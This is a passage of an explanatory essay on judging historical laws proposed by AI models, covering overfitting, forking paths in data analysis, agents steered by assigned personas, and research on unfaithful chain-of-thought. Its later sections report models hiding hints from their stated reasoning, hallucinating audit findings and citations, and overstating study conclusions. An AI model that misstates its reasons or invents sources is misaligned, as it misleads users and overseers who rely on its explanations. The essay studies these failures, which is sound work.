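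One of their examples is a real claim much like the debt rule. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt over 90% of national income have slower economic growth. American politicians used the figure in budget debates, but the finding did not hold up when other economists repeated the analysis. Critics also pointed out that slow growth might cause high debt.

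More data would help if it covered more independent states, because m would rise and the bound would fall. More facts about the same 20 states would instead raise b, because they would supply more quantities to build rules from. An AI model that reads everything ever written about 20 states mostly gains this kind of data. Calude and Longo want to combine data mining with theory, not abandon it.

### Whether simpler rules deserve more trust

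A traditional defence against overfitting is to prefer simple rules, a principle known as Occam's razor. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a reason for this that does not assume the world is simple. Data contain noise as well as real regularities. A family of rules with more adjustable numbers can fit the noise more closely, so its best-fitting rule will look better on old data than on new data. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how much to correct for this in large samples. The correction subtracts one for each adjustable number from the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting rule gives to the data.

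If every heavily indebted state has the same probability of civil war, the value that best fits 18 wars in 20 states is 90%. The natural logarithm of the probability of those outcomes is then −6.5, and subtracting 1 for the one fitted probability gives a score of −7.5. Now suppose that four of the 20 states are maritime, including the two that had no civil war, and that maritime states have their own probability. The best-fitting values are 50% for the maritime states and 100% for the other 16. The logarithm rises to −2.8, and subtracting 2 for the two fitted probabilities gives −4.8, so the more complicated rule scores higher.

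Twenty states are not a large sample, but a worse problem is that the correction adjusts only for the extra number, not for the search that came up with the word "maritime". If we attached a label to four of the 20 states at random, it would cover both exceptions about 3% of the time, so a model that tried 30 unrelated labels would probably find one that worked. Forster and Sober discussed an extreme version of this problem themselves. After seeing the data, someone could define a family with only one member, which fits perfectly and has no adjustable numbers.

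Counting adjustable numbers can also mislead when nobody cheats. The theory that war comes whenever a regular wave is above its midpoint has only one adjustable number, the wavelength. Yet we can find a set of dates of any size for which some wavelength will match whatever pattern of war and peace we choose. Sterkenburg therefore prefers to measure the simplicity of a whole set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set can match every possible pattern. By this measure, the wave theory is infinitely complex.

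An individual rule has no such fixed measure, because its length depends on the language we write it in. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines a description language as any function that assigns each rule a string of zeros and ones. In English, at eight bits per character, the debt rule takes 728 bits. If we identify it by its number in the list of 10,000 combinations above, it takes 14. We could also invent the word "overborrowed" for a state whose debt service passes a third of revenue before 1800, or half of revenue after that. In a language that had this word but no simple way to express a fixed threshold, a rule about overborrowed states would be short, and the debt rule would need an extra clause about dates.

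The bound still holds despite this objection, provided that we choose the language before seeing the data, because it depends on how many rules we allow and not on what they are like. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that the same number of arbitrary rules would give the same results. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later showed that an "Anti-Occam" method, which chooses from a small set of complicated rules, gets a similar guarantee. The debt rule therefore gains no support from being short, though it would gain some if it came from a short list that someone had drawn up before looking at the 20 states.

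The philosopher John Norton draws the stronger conclusion that appeals to simplicity only stand in for facts about the subject. On his view, we should trust a short rule about debt only if we have reason to think that our terms match how states work. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, answers that a preference for simplicity can be a good strategy even if the truth is complex. We can divide a large collection of rules into sets of increasing flexibility, and accept a rule from a more flexible set only if its better fit outweighs the added risk of overfitting. This gives a guarantee however we divide the collection, and a stronger one if the best rule is in one of the simpler sets. This is a convincing defence of the strategy, but it doesn't make any particular simple law of history more likely to be true.

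### What a more capable model changes

A more capable model can search through more rules. If it tried 10 million unrelated rules instead of 10,000, about 2,000 would match at least 18 of the 20 coin tosses by chance, and nine or ten would match all 20. A thousandfold increase adds only about 10 bits to the description of a rule, so about 69 more independent cases would make up for it at the 10% level, if the rule had no exceptions. Those cases are easy to collect in many fields, but there may not be 69 more independent large states with usable debt records.

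A more capable model may also be better at choosing which rules to try. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) describes how a prior that favours likely rules lets us write those rules in fewer bits, which lowers the bound. A model with a good knowledge of public finance could give short descriptions to rules about debt and long ones to rules about the king's star sign. A known mechanism could help in the same way, for instance if studies of other countries had shown that debt leads elites to fight over taxes.

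But this knowledge must not come from the 20 states. If a model favours debt because the historians in its training text blamed debt for the same wars, it has in effect chosen its language after seeing the data, so the bound no longer holds.

There is some evidence that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, have a built-in tendency to learn simple patterns. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this is part of why they do well on new data. But this tendency concerns what a network learns in training, and it may not extend to the laws a trained model writes on request, such as the tarot-card rules that o3 proposed for random numbers, which were not simple.

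More capable models would probably help most by finding more cases. A model that could read neglected tax registers in many languages might find debt figures for states that had little contact with the original 20. We would learn more about the debt rule by testing it on a few dozen such states than by finding any number of new rules that fit the original 20.

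## How prior belief steers the analysis of data

Suppose someone finds those few dozen new states and checks the debt rule against them. They still have to decide which conflicts were civil wars, which loans were debts, and what to do about years with no surviving accounts. Any belief or doubt they already have about the rule can influence each decision, even if they are honest.

In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the term "forking paths" for the many defensible choices in analysing data, any of which could have given a different result. Searching through thousands of rules is an obvious way to find a false one, but Gelman and Loken argued that even an analyst who runs a single test can go wrong if they chose it after seeing the data, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) explain in *ForkSCOPE*. The usual measure of statistical strength, the p-value, is the probability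 that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one found. It assumes that the analyst would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

Suppose an analyst who believes the debt rule is classifying the Fronde. The French crown was deep in debt and armies fought in the countryside, so the analyst counts it as a civil war. If the crown had owed almost nothing, the same analyst might have noticed that the revolts began over taxes and offices and left the monarchy standing, and counted them as unrest. Both classifications are defensible, and the analyst makes only one of them. Since the Fronde would have supported the rule in either case, it does not test the rule.

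### Missing records and moralizing gods

A dispute about religion shows how much one choice in analyzing data can matter. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in gods who punish people for wronging each other helped strangers cooperate, which allowed societies to grow large and complex. If so, complexity should rise faster after these "moralizing gods" appear than before.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They used records on 414 past societies from 30 regions in Seshat, the historical database of Peter Turchin's team, and combined 51 measures of social complexity into one score from 0 to 1. In the 12 regions with scores from both before and after moralizing gods appeared, complexity grew more than five times faster before than after. In ten of these regions, the gods appeared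 within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to a population of about a million. The result held when the researchers varied the type of god, the complexity measures, the dating and the time windows.

These checks did not cover how the analysis handled missing data, which the paper never mentioned. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the database listed the presence of moralizing gods as unknown in 490 of 801 observations, or 61%. The analysis code treated all 490 as known absences. Most came from smaller societies, which often left no writing that could have recorded a belief. In the data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawaii when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although Hawaiians had probably believed in such gods well before. Only one of the 12 regions, the middle Yellow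 River valley in China, had a known absence before the first known presence.

Beheim and colleagues first left out the unknown cases, then filled them in using two standard methods. Each time, even societies with scores near 0 were about as likely to have moralizing gods as societies at the million-person threshold were in the original analysis. When the researchers moved each first appearance of these gods a century earlier, the smallest step in the data, the main result reversed, and complexity grew faster after the gods appeared.

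The same mistake could produce the debt rule. A state with few surviving records has few recorded debts and few recorded wars. If a model treats missing records as zeros, badly documented states will look peaceful and free of debt, and debt will seem to go with war even if the two are unrelated.

However, the critics had made choices too. In six of the 12 regions, moralizing gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries. The recorded population of three of these regions rose from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century, because the database gave them the population of the empire that absorbed them. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, the original team objected that the reanalysis mishandled such cases. Moving the date back a century could put the gods in a region before the people who brought them. When Beheim and colleagues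 left out these six regions, they found no clear difference in growth before and after the gods, and had to move the dates back 300 years to reverse the original result. They made a strong case that the original evidence was inadequate, but a weaker one that the gods came first.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021, according to a note that Keio University, where one of them worked, added to its 2019 announcement of the findings. Their corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), fixed the treatment of missing data, expanded the database, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods.

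In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) replaced the yes-or-no question about gods with ten variables, such as whether punishment fell on the individual wrongdoer or the whole community. They then tested whether conditions in one century predicted what came later, and concluded that warfare, supported by the available resources, drove both social complexity and moralizing religion. If so, the two are correlated because they share causes, and neither needs to have produced the other.

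Critics of this work objected that the database now listed beliefs as "inferred absent" without a basis in the historical record. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) pointed to 210 pages of historical narrative and 219 pages of tables justifying these entries. This is an improvement because a specialist can now challenge the entry for a particular society. But an inferred absence is still a judgement, and other researchers could reasonably judge some cases differently. The original conclusion may be true even though the first paper did not establish it.

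Each side found roughly what it had already argued. Ara Norenzayan, one of Beheim's co-authors, had proposed an early version of the Big Gods hypothesis, while Turchin had argued since 2006 that warfare explained the spread of moralizing religion. This does not show that their beliefs affected their results, since researchers may hold a view because the evidence favours it. To find out, we would need to assign beliefs to analysts at random and give them all the same data, which is hard to do with people but easy with AI agents.

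### Giving agents opposite beliefs

The experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) started from a study in which 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same international survey to find out whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Teams opposed to immigration tended to find that it reduced support, and teams in favour tended to find the opposite. For a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two sides' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 points on average.

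Miao and colleagues gave the same question to agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, instructions describing who the agent should be. One was a scientist who strongly believed that immigration laws should be much tougher. Every persona also included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none included a requested result.

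Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it ran ten analyses and had access to the results of earlier rounds. At the end it chose one of its 100 analyses as its main finding. With 20 agents for each persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

On immigration, the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. Agents with opposed personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions. Opposing agents differed much more than opposing people in how strong they made their evidence look. The average gap in the Z-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, was 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for people.

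The researchers then made null data by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any remaining link to welfare attitudes was accidental. The opposed agents still differed by 0.8 points, 40% of their gap on the real data. Both groups had the same shuffled figures, so the difference must have come from how the agents analysed them.

Most of the reports looked sound. One AI agent checked the statistics and repaired them where necessary, and another then found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. The gaps above come from those 137. Three people with PhD-level statistical training also reviewed each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports, or 78%. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the 78% is a rough measure of quality. But even perfect reviewers could not have detected the selection,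 because they saw a summary of the chosen analysis and nothing about the other 99.

The immigration personas held strong views and trusted their own judgement about which findings were credible. Every round also began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question." The 72% therefore does not measure how biased a model is without an assigned belief. The experiment shows that an assigned belief, repeated in this way, is enough to produce opposite conclusions. People who ask a model to show how debt destroys states may be giving it a belief similarly, though probably a weaker one.

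### How the belief enters

Because the agents' work was recorded, Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap developed. In the first round, opposed agents got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and widened again when each agent selected its main finding. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

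Exploration went wrong partly because agents looked harder for problems in results that contradicted their views. Two agents with opposite views on immigration both ran a simple analysis and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent reported a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning other differences between countries, and set out to adjust for them. The adjustment was sound, and the anti-immigration agent had the same reason to make it. Across all the agents' analyses, this adjustment made a negative result somewhat more likely.

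The agents also favoured measures that suited their views. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using new arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. For the debt rule, a similar choice would be between the total a state owed and its yearly payments. Someone who read only the final report would see a reasonable measure of debt but not know which others the agent had tried.

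It is less clear how much a stated belief matters without reminders. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) combined three datasets, four models and five personas in 4,946 runs. The AI agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their general ideology. One persona was neutral, one thought the hypothesis was probably false, and one was convinced it was true. The other two were told to search for analyses that supported it, and one of them was told to find the strongest possible support by any means.

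The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming between the sceptical persona and the one told to search hardest for support. But believing or doubting the hypothesis made only a modest difference without instructions to search for support. Bertran and colleagues note that earlier studies of human teams had also found only a weak link between prior beliefs and results. One was a 2022 paper on the same immigration project that supplied Miao's human comparison, so the evidence from that project that belief steers human researchers depends on how the data are analysed.

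Several differences could explain why belief mattered more in Miao's experiment. Its agents had 100 attempts and a reminder in every round, and some of their assigned beliefs were political. Bertran and colleagues also specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, but this is probably not the main reason, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap on immigration when they specified the quantity too. Nobody seems to have tested the other explanations separately.

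Bertran's experiment also suggests a better kind of review, in which an AI auditor reads the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected 34% of all runs, with rates of 57% for the persona that searched hardest and 23% for the neutral persona. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. In another test, agents received the method that one human team had documented for the red-card question. Their estimates clustered around that team's original result, so in that case specifying the method removed most of the room for different results.

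### The m-value

If many defensible analyses are possible, we can ask how unusual the reported one is among them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines different data, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines different analyses. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

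The doubling allows for the fact that a result could be unusually high or unusually low.

Suppose 200 sound analyses test the debt rule on the same set of states, each estimating how much more often heavily indebted states fell into civil war than other states. A report puts the difference at 40 percentage points, and only three of the 200 analyses give a figure that high. The smaller share is 3/200, and m is twice that, or 0.03. If the report had put the difference at 12 points, and 90 of the 200 gave at least that much, m would be 0.90. The 40-point report might have a very low p-value and pass every review, but a reader would now know that an unusual analysis produced it.

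To get the 200 analyses, we could use what Miao and colleagues call the Agentic Bootstrap. A model writes personas for and against the claim and a neutral one, and several agents run under each persona. The researchers record every analysis the agents try, including those they don't choose, and keep the ones that pass review. On immigration, this left 4,392 analyses from 60 runs, for about $100 in total. The estimate was negative in 71% of the analyses. The middle 95% had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, which range from strong evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare to fairly strong evidence that it increases support.

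Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If people had reported typical analyses from this collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the human results with a p-value below 0.05, the share was 40%, compared with 16.7% for similar results from the agents. The researchers take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical method that the agents never tried, so some of those results could be unusual because people and agents work differently, not because anyone picked them for their conclusions.

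### What the m-value misses

An m-value shows where a claim lies among the sampled analyses, which may all share a mistake. Suppose agents had analysed the Seshat data in 2019 and all treated gods as absent wherever their presence was unknown. The *Nature* paper's result would have been typical, with an m-value perhaps close to 1. An analysis that left out the unknown cases would have looked extreme, although it handled the evidence better. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask how someone chose an analysis, and a high one is little reassurance if the agents share the same mistake.

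Opposed personas do not remove this problem, because an agent assigned to believe in the debt rule and one assigned to doubt it may have learned the same bad habit from the same textbooks. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on 93% of the judgements about whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05. So the results don't depend much on which of these two models is used. But models trained on much the same writing could agree because they share a bias, and adding more agents of the same kind would only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

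The sample can also leave out choices that nobody thought to vary. Miao's instructions listed seven kinds of choice for agents to explore, whereas Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to find the choices in finished analyses. They used Claude models to extract decisions from the code and reports of 223 analyses of the red-card question, 204 by Bertran's agents and 19 by human teams. They found 317 decision points, or forks, with 777 options in total. Only 17 forks were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and that the analyses were substantially split between options. Bertran and colleagues' list was missing 60% of the forks that analyses reached most often.

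One of the forks most closely associated with an agent's verdict was how to handle players with no skin-tone rating, a choice much like the one about unknown gods. Balaji and colleagues also found that 7% to 9% of decisions were in the code but not in the written report. These numbers are approximate, since repeated attempts to group the same options gave 281 to 317 forks, and the share of unreported decisions roughly doubled when a different Claude model did the reading. They still support publishing the code along with the report, because a reader of the 2019 paper could have found the decisive choice only in the code.

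Calculating the m-value also assumes that the data are accurate. If a model hallucinated the debt figures for half the states, all 200 analyses will use those false figures. If a model produced the debt rule from memory, there is no fixed dataset to reanalyse until someone builds one.

### When the model's own guess becomes the belief

A model can also acquire a prior belief without a persona, by making an early guess and then looking for support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people given this task guess "even numbers going up by two" and test sets such as 8, 10, 12, but every set that fits this guess also fits the rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow. Only six of Wason's participants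 got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 found it eventually.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this game for eleven models in *Failing to Falsify*, with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 turns per game. Most models proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that didn't, and the models that tried sets that didn't fit more often tended to find the rule more often. Without special instructions, the success rate ranged from 6% for one of the smallest models to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

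The researchers then tried two prompts that had helped people. In one, they told the model to choose a property of its last set and try the opposite. In the other, they asked it to look for two rules, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't. Among the six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 56%. The five models that answered without first reasoning improved from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt. All eleven are older than the models people now use for research, so the rates are probably out of date, but prompting this way takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

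Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such tests can expose the error. Another heavily indebted state is a fair test of the debt rule, since a lasting peace there would count against it. But if most large states fall into civil war regardless of debt, an agent that looks only at heavily indebted ones will keep finding civil wars and won't discover its mistake.

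## Whether a model's stated reasons show where its claim came from

Researchers could trace how an assigned belief changed an agent's results because they had a record of every analysis it ran. Someone who asks a chatbot why large states collapse gets only the debt rule and some reasons for it. Good reasons are no substitute for the record, because a model could explain how debt leads to civil war without having found the pattern by examining states.

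A model's explanation is generated text, like the rest of its output, and experiments show that it can omit or misstate what produced an answer. A good explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the model found its pattern in historical data. This conclusion probably depends on every step of the argument, and some steps hold more strongly than others.

### Confabulation, lying and hallucination

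Confabulation began as a clinical term. Patients with certain brain lesions give plausible explanations of their own behaviour that have nothing to do with its causes. Chacón Sartori (2026) notes in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that these patients believe what they say, so they are not lying.

Healthy people do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. According to *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), people will even give convincing reasons for a choice they never made if an experimenter secretly switches the result.

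Confabulation also differs from hallucination, because a confabulated explanation can consist entirely of true statements. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that checked large batches of documents for planted errors hallucinated findings, complete with page numbers and supposed quotations. If a model repeats a rule from a book in its training text and then supports it with accurate figures for French debt in 1788, the explanation contains no hallucination, but it is a confabulation if those figures played no part in producing the claim.

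We can test for confabulation by changing something that affects a model's answer and checking whether its explanation mentions it. We can do this without answering the harder question of whether a model believes anything.

### Whether explanations mention what changed the answer

Models learn to explain from human explanations, which are full of words like "because" and "therefore". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that this is largely why their explanations sound convincing. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT confidently replied that it was, but the case did not exist.

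However, a generated explanation can still be accurate, so knowing that it was generated doesn't settle whether it gives the real reason for the claim. A reasoning model's written steps can affect its answer, because the model produces each word from the text so far. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied a good deal from task to task.

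The best evidence from ordinary questions comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025), which tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. For example, one pair covers which of two films came out later, with the films swapped in the second question. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked in a separate conversation whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

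The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. The rate was 13.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed a small amount of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when allowed much more reasoning. It sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no, whereas with less reasoning it had often declined to answer for lack of information.

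Another possible explanation for these results is that changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts the model used, so faulty recall might account for many of them. But in about 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and switched its argument, which recall cannot explain. The lean towards yes or no was also partly detectable in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

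Young tested 12 newer models whose weights anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. In a similar earlier experiment, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rates look far worse than Arcuschin and colleagues' because he counted only answers that a hint had changed. His rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

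Whether a reader sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer matters as much as which model they use. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An answer is shorter and has to leave things out, but someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

A model's account of what would have changed its answer is also unreliable. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 to alter a word problem so that its answer would become 25. When given the altered problem, it answered 26, and such failures were common.

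These models are all older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better. But the experiments used questions with known answers, where a bad reason is easier to catch. A claim about why states collapse may have several good arguments for it, so a model could switch between them without contradicting itself.

### Explaining a result and its opposite

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a study of American soldiers in the Second World War and listed several supposed findings, then revealed that every one was "the direct opposite of what actually was found", in a passage that Grogan-Kaylor quotes in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*. According to the list, better-educated men had shown more symptoms of neurosis, men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners had coped better with the heat of the South Sea Islands.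 A reader might have thought these false statements too obvious to be worth paying to discover.

The trick works because people can easily think of a reason for either result. *Hindsight Devalues Science* describes a 1983 experiment in which Daphna Baratz showed students true findings, such as that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times, and the opposites of those findings. Students rated both as what they would have predicted. History is especially open to this because we usually know how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) found that people who were told the outcome of an event judged that outcome more likely in retrospect, whether or not the report was true.

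We could use Lazarsfeld's device to test how much a model's explanation of the debt rule supports the rule. We tell the model in one conversation that heavily indebted states fell into civil war more often than others, and in a new conversation that they did so less often. Each time we ask why, and people who don't know the real finding rate how convincing the explanation is. The reversed finding should not be hard to explain, since lenders want the government that owes them money to survive.

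If raters find the two accounts equally convincing, the quality of the original explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and we should ignore it. This would not count against the rule itself, since the soldiers' real behaviour was also no easier to explain than its opposite. The raters should be people, because *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that models tend to accept one statement as the explanation of another if the two share vocabulary, and accounts of debt and war share a lot of vocabulary whether they argue for the rule or its opposite.

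Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs this test on laws of history. The closest is *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the same answers to common-sense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was plausible because it is private, and implausible because many people share one. The researchers then collected 3,000 ratings from people, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

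| Average rating by people | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both arguments | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

On the social questions, a right answer with an argument against it scored slightly lower than a wrong answer with an argument for it. One-sided arguments therefore erased a large difference in plausibility. When people saw both arguments, more than half of the original difference remained. This is a good reason to ask a model to explain the opposite result too. But people already know a lot about everyday things like bedrooms and radios. Readers who know little about the finances of past states may be unable to judge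 which result is right when the two arguments are equally persuasive.

A finance experiment shows how easily a model can produce rival explanations for the same pattern. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, searched more than 30,000 quantities built from company accounts for ones that predict stock returns, and kept 96 that passed strict tests. A model, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote three papers about each one, each with a different theory. One theory might attribute the higher returns to risk, for example, and another to investors' mistakes. The model took less than a minute per paper and made up some of the citations.

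A mechanical search found all 96 patterns before the model wrote anything, so none of the 288 theories led to a discovery, even if some are true. Someone who read only one of the papers could easily assume that its theory had come first. The experiment did not test whether the model would have written equally good papers about chance patterns, but the rules o3 devised for random numbers suggest it would at least have tried.

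### Whether the model is repeating an existing theory

If a model didn't find the debt rule in data, it probably drew on the books it learned from. Karl Marx held that conflict between classes drives history, and Oswald Spengler held that civilisations grow and decay like living things. Peter Turchin argues that states break down when ordinary people become poorer, too many members of the elite compete for too few positions, and the government runs short of money. A model could produce the debt rule by adding numbers to the last part of Turchin's theory. Turchin's evidence might then give the rule some support, but the model's agreement with him would add none, because the model would be repeating what it learned from him.

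If the model's reasons don't mention Turchin, it is less likely to have recalled his theory, but how much less depends on how often models mention the sources they use. Suppose that recall and working from data were equally likely to begin with, and that models never cite a source they did not use. If models mention the sources they did use 40% of the time, roughly the lowest rate Young found for hints, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers the probability of recall only from 50% to 38%. If they mention them 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%.

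The true rate for remembered theories could be lower than either. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An established theory is more like a helpful hint. A model can also refer back to a hint in its prompt, but it has no record of its training text.

A better approach is to search for the theory ourselves. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ClaimNov, a program that splits a research proposal into separate claims, usually two or three. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims in a collection of earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each one covers the new claim. A stronger model then either passes the proposal or rejects it and names the earlier paper. To test the program, the researchers had a model disguise 95 published papers in four ways,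 the hardest of which rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised versions (97%) and named the right source for 366. It also rejected 1.5% of 400 ideas that did not appear in the earlier papers and that researchers later published, at least in part.

Those were AI papers, and each disguised paper's source was one of at most 20 in the collection. Writing about public debt goes back centuries in many languages, so tracing the debt rule's origins would be much harder. Checking each claim separately would still be useful, because the link between debt and revolt is old, while the one-third threshold and the 30-year limit may be new. Those numbers are also the part of the rule most likely to be overfitted. A match would show only that someone had the idea earlier, since the model could have reached it independently.

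We can test whether a model can infer the rule by changing the data. We give one agent records of the 20 states and some lightly indebted ones, without names or dates. We give a new agent the same records with the outcomes reversed, so that the lightly indebted states have the civil wars. A rule inferred from the records should reverse too. If both agents report that heavy debt leads to war, the rule didn't come from the records. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) recommends interventions of this kind and calls explanations "objects requiring validation rather than … evidence in themselves".

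But passing this test shows only that a model can infer the rule, not that it did so when it first proposed it. Establishing that would require a transcript of the original conversation, and perhaps of earlier ones. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that reports of discoveries by AI generally lack these transcripts, and that many models carry summaries from one chat to the next. A user who discussed Turchin last week may therefore have supplied the theory. Developers also keep updating their models, so even the person who obtained the rule may be unable to repeat the experiment.

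### How a narrow finding becomes a sweeping one

A grand claim could also come from a sound but much narrower finding. A historian might have written that debt rose before revolts in several seventeenth-century monarchies. If the model leaves out the century and the monarchies, it turns this finding into a law about states in general.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that models often drop the limits on a study's conclusions when summarising it. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of a specific group, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood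 sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 contained more generalised conclusions than the abstracts they summarised, and the excess was between 26% and 73% of the number of abstracts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

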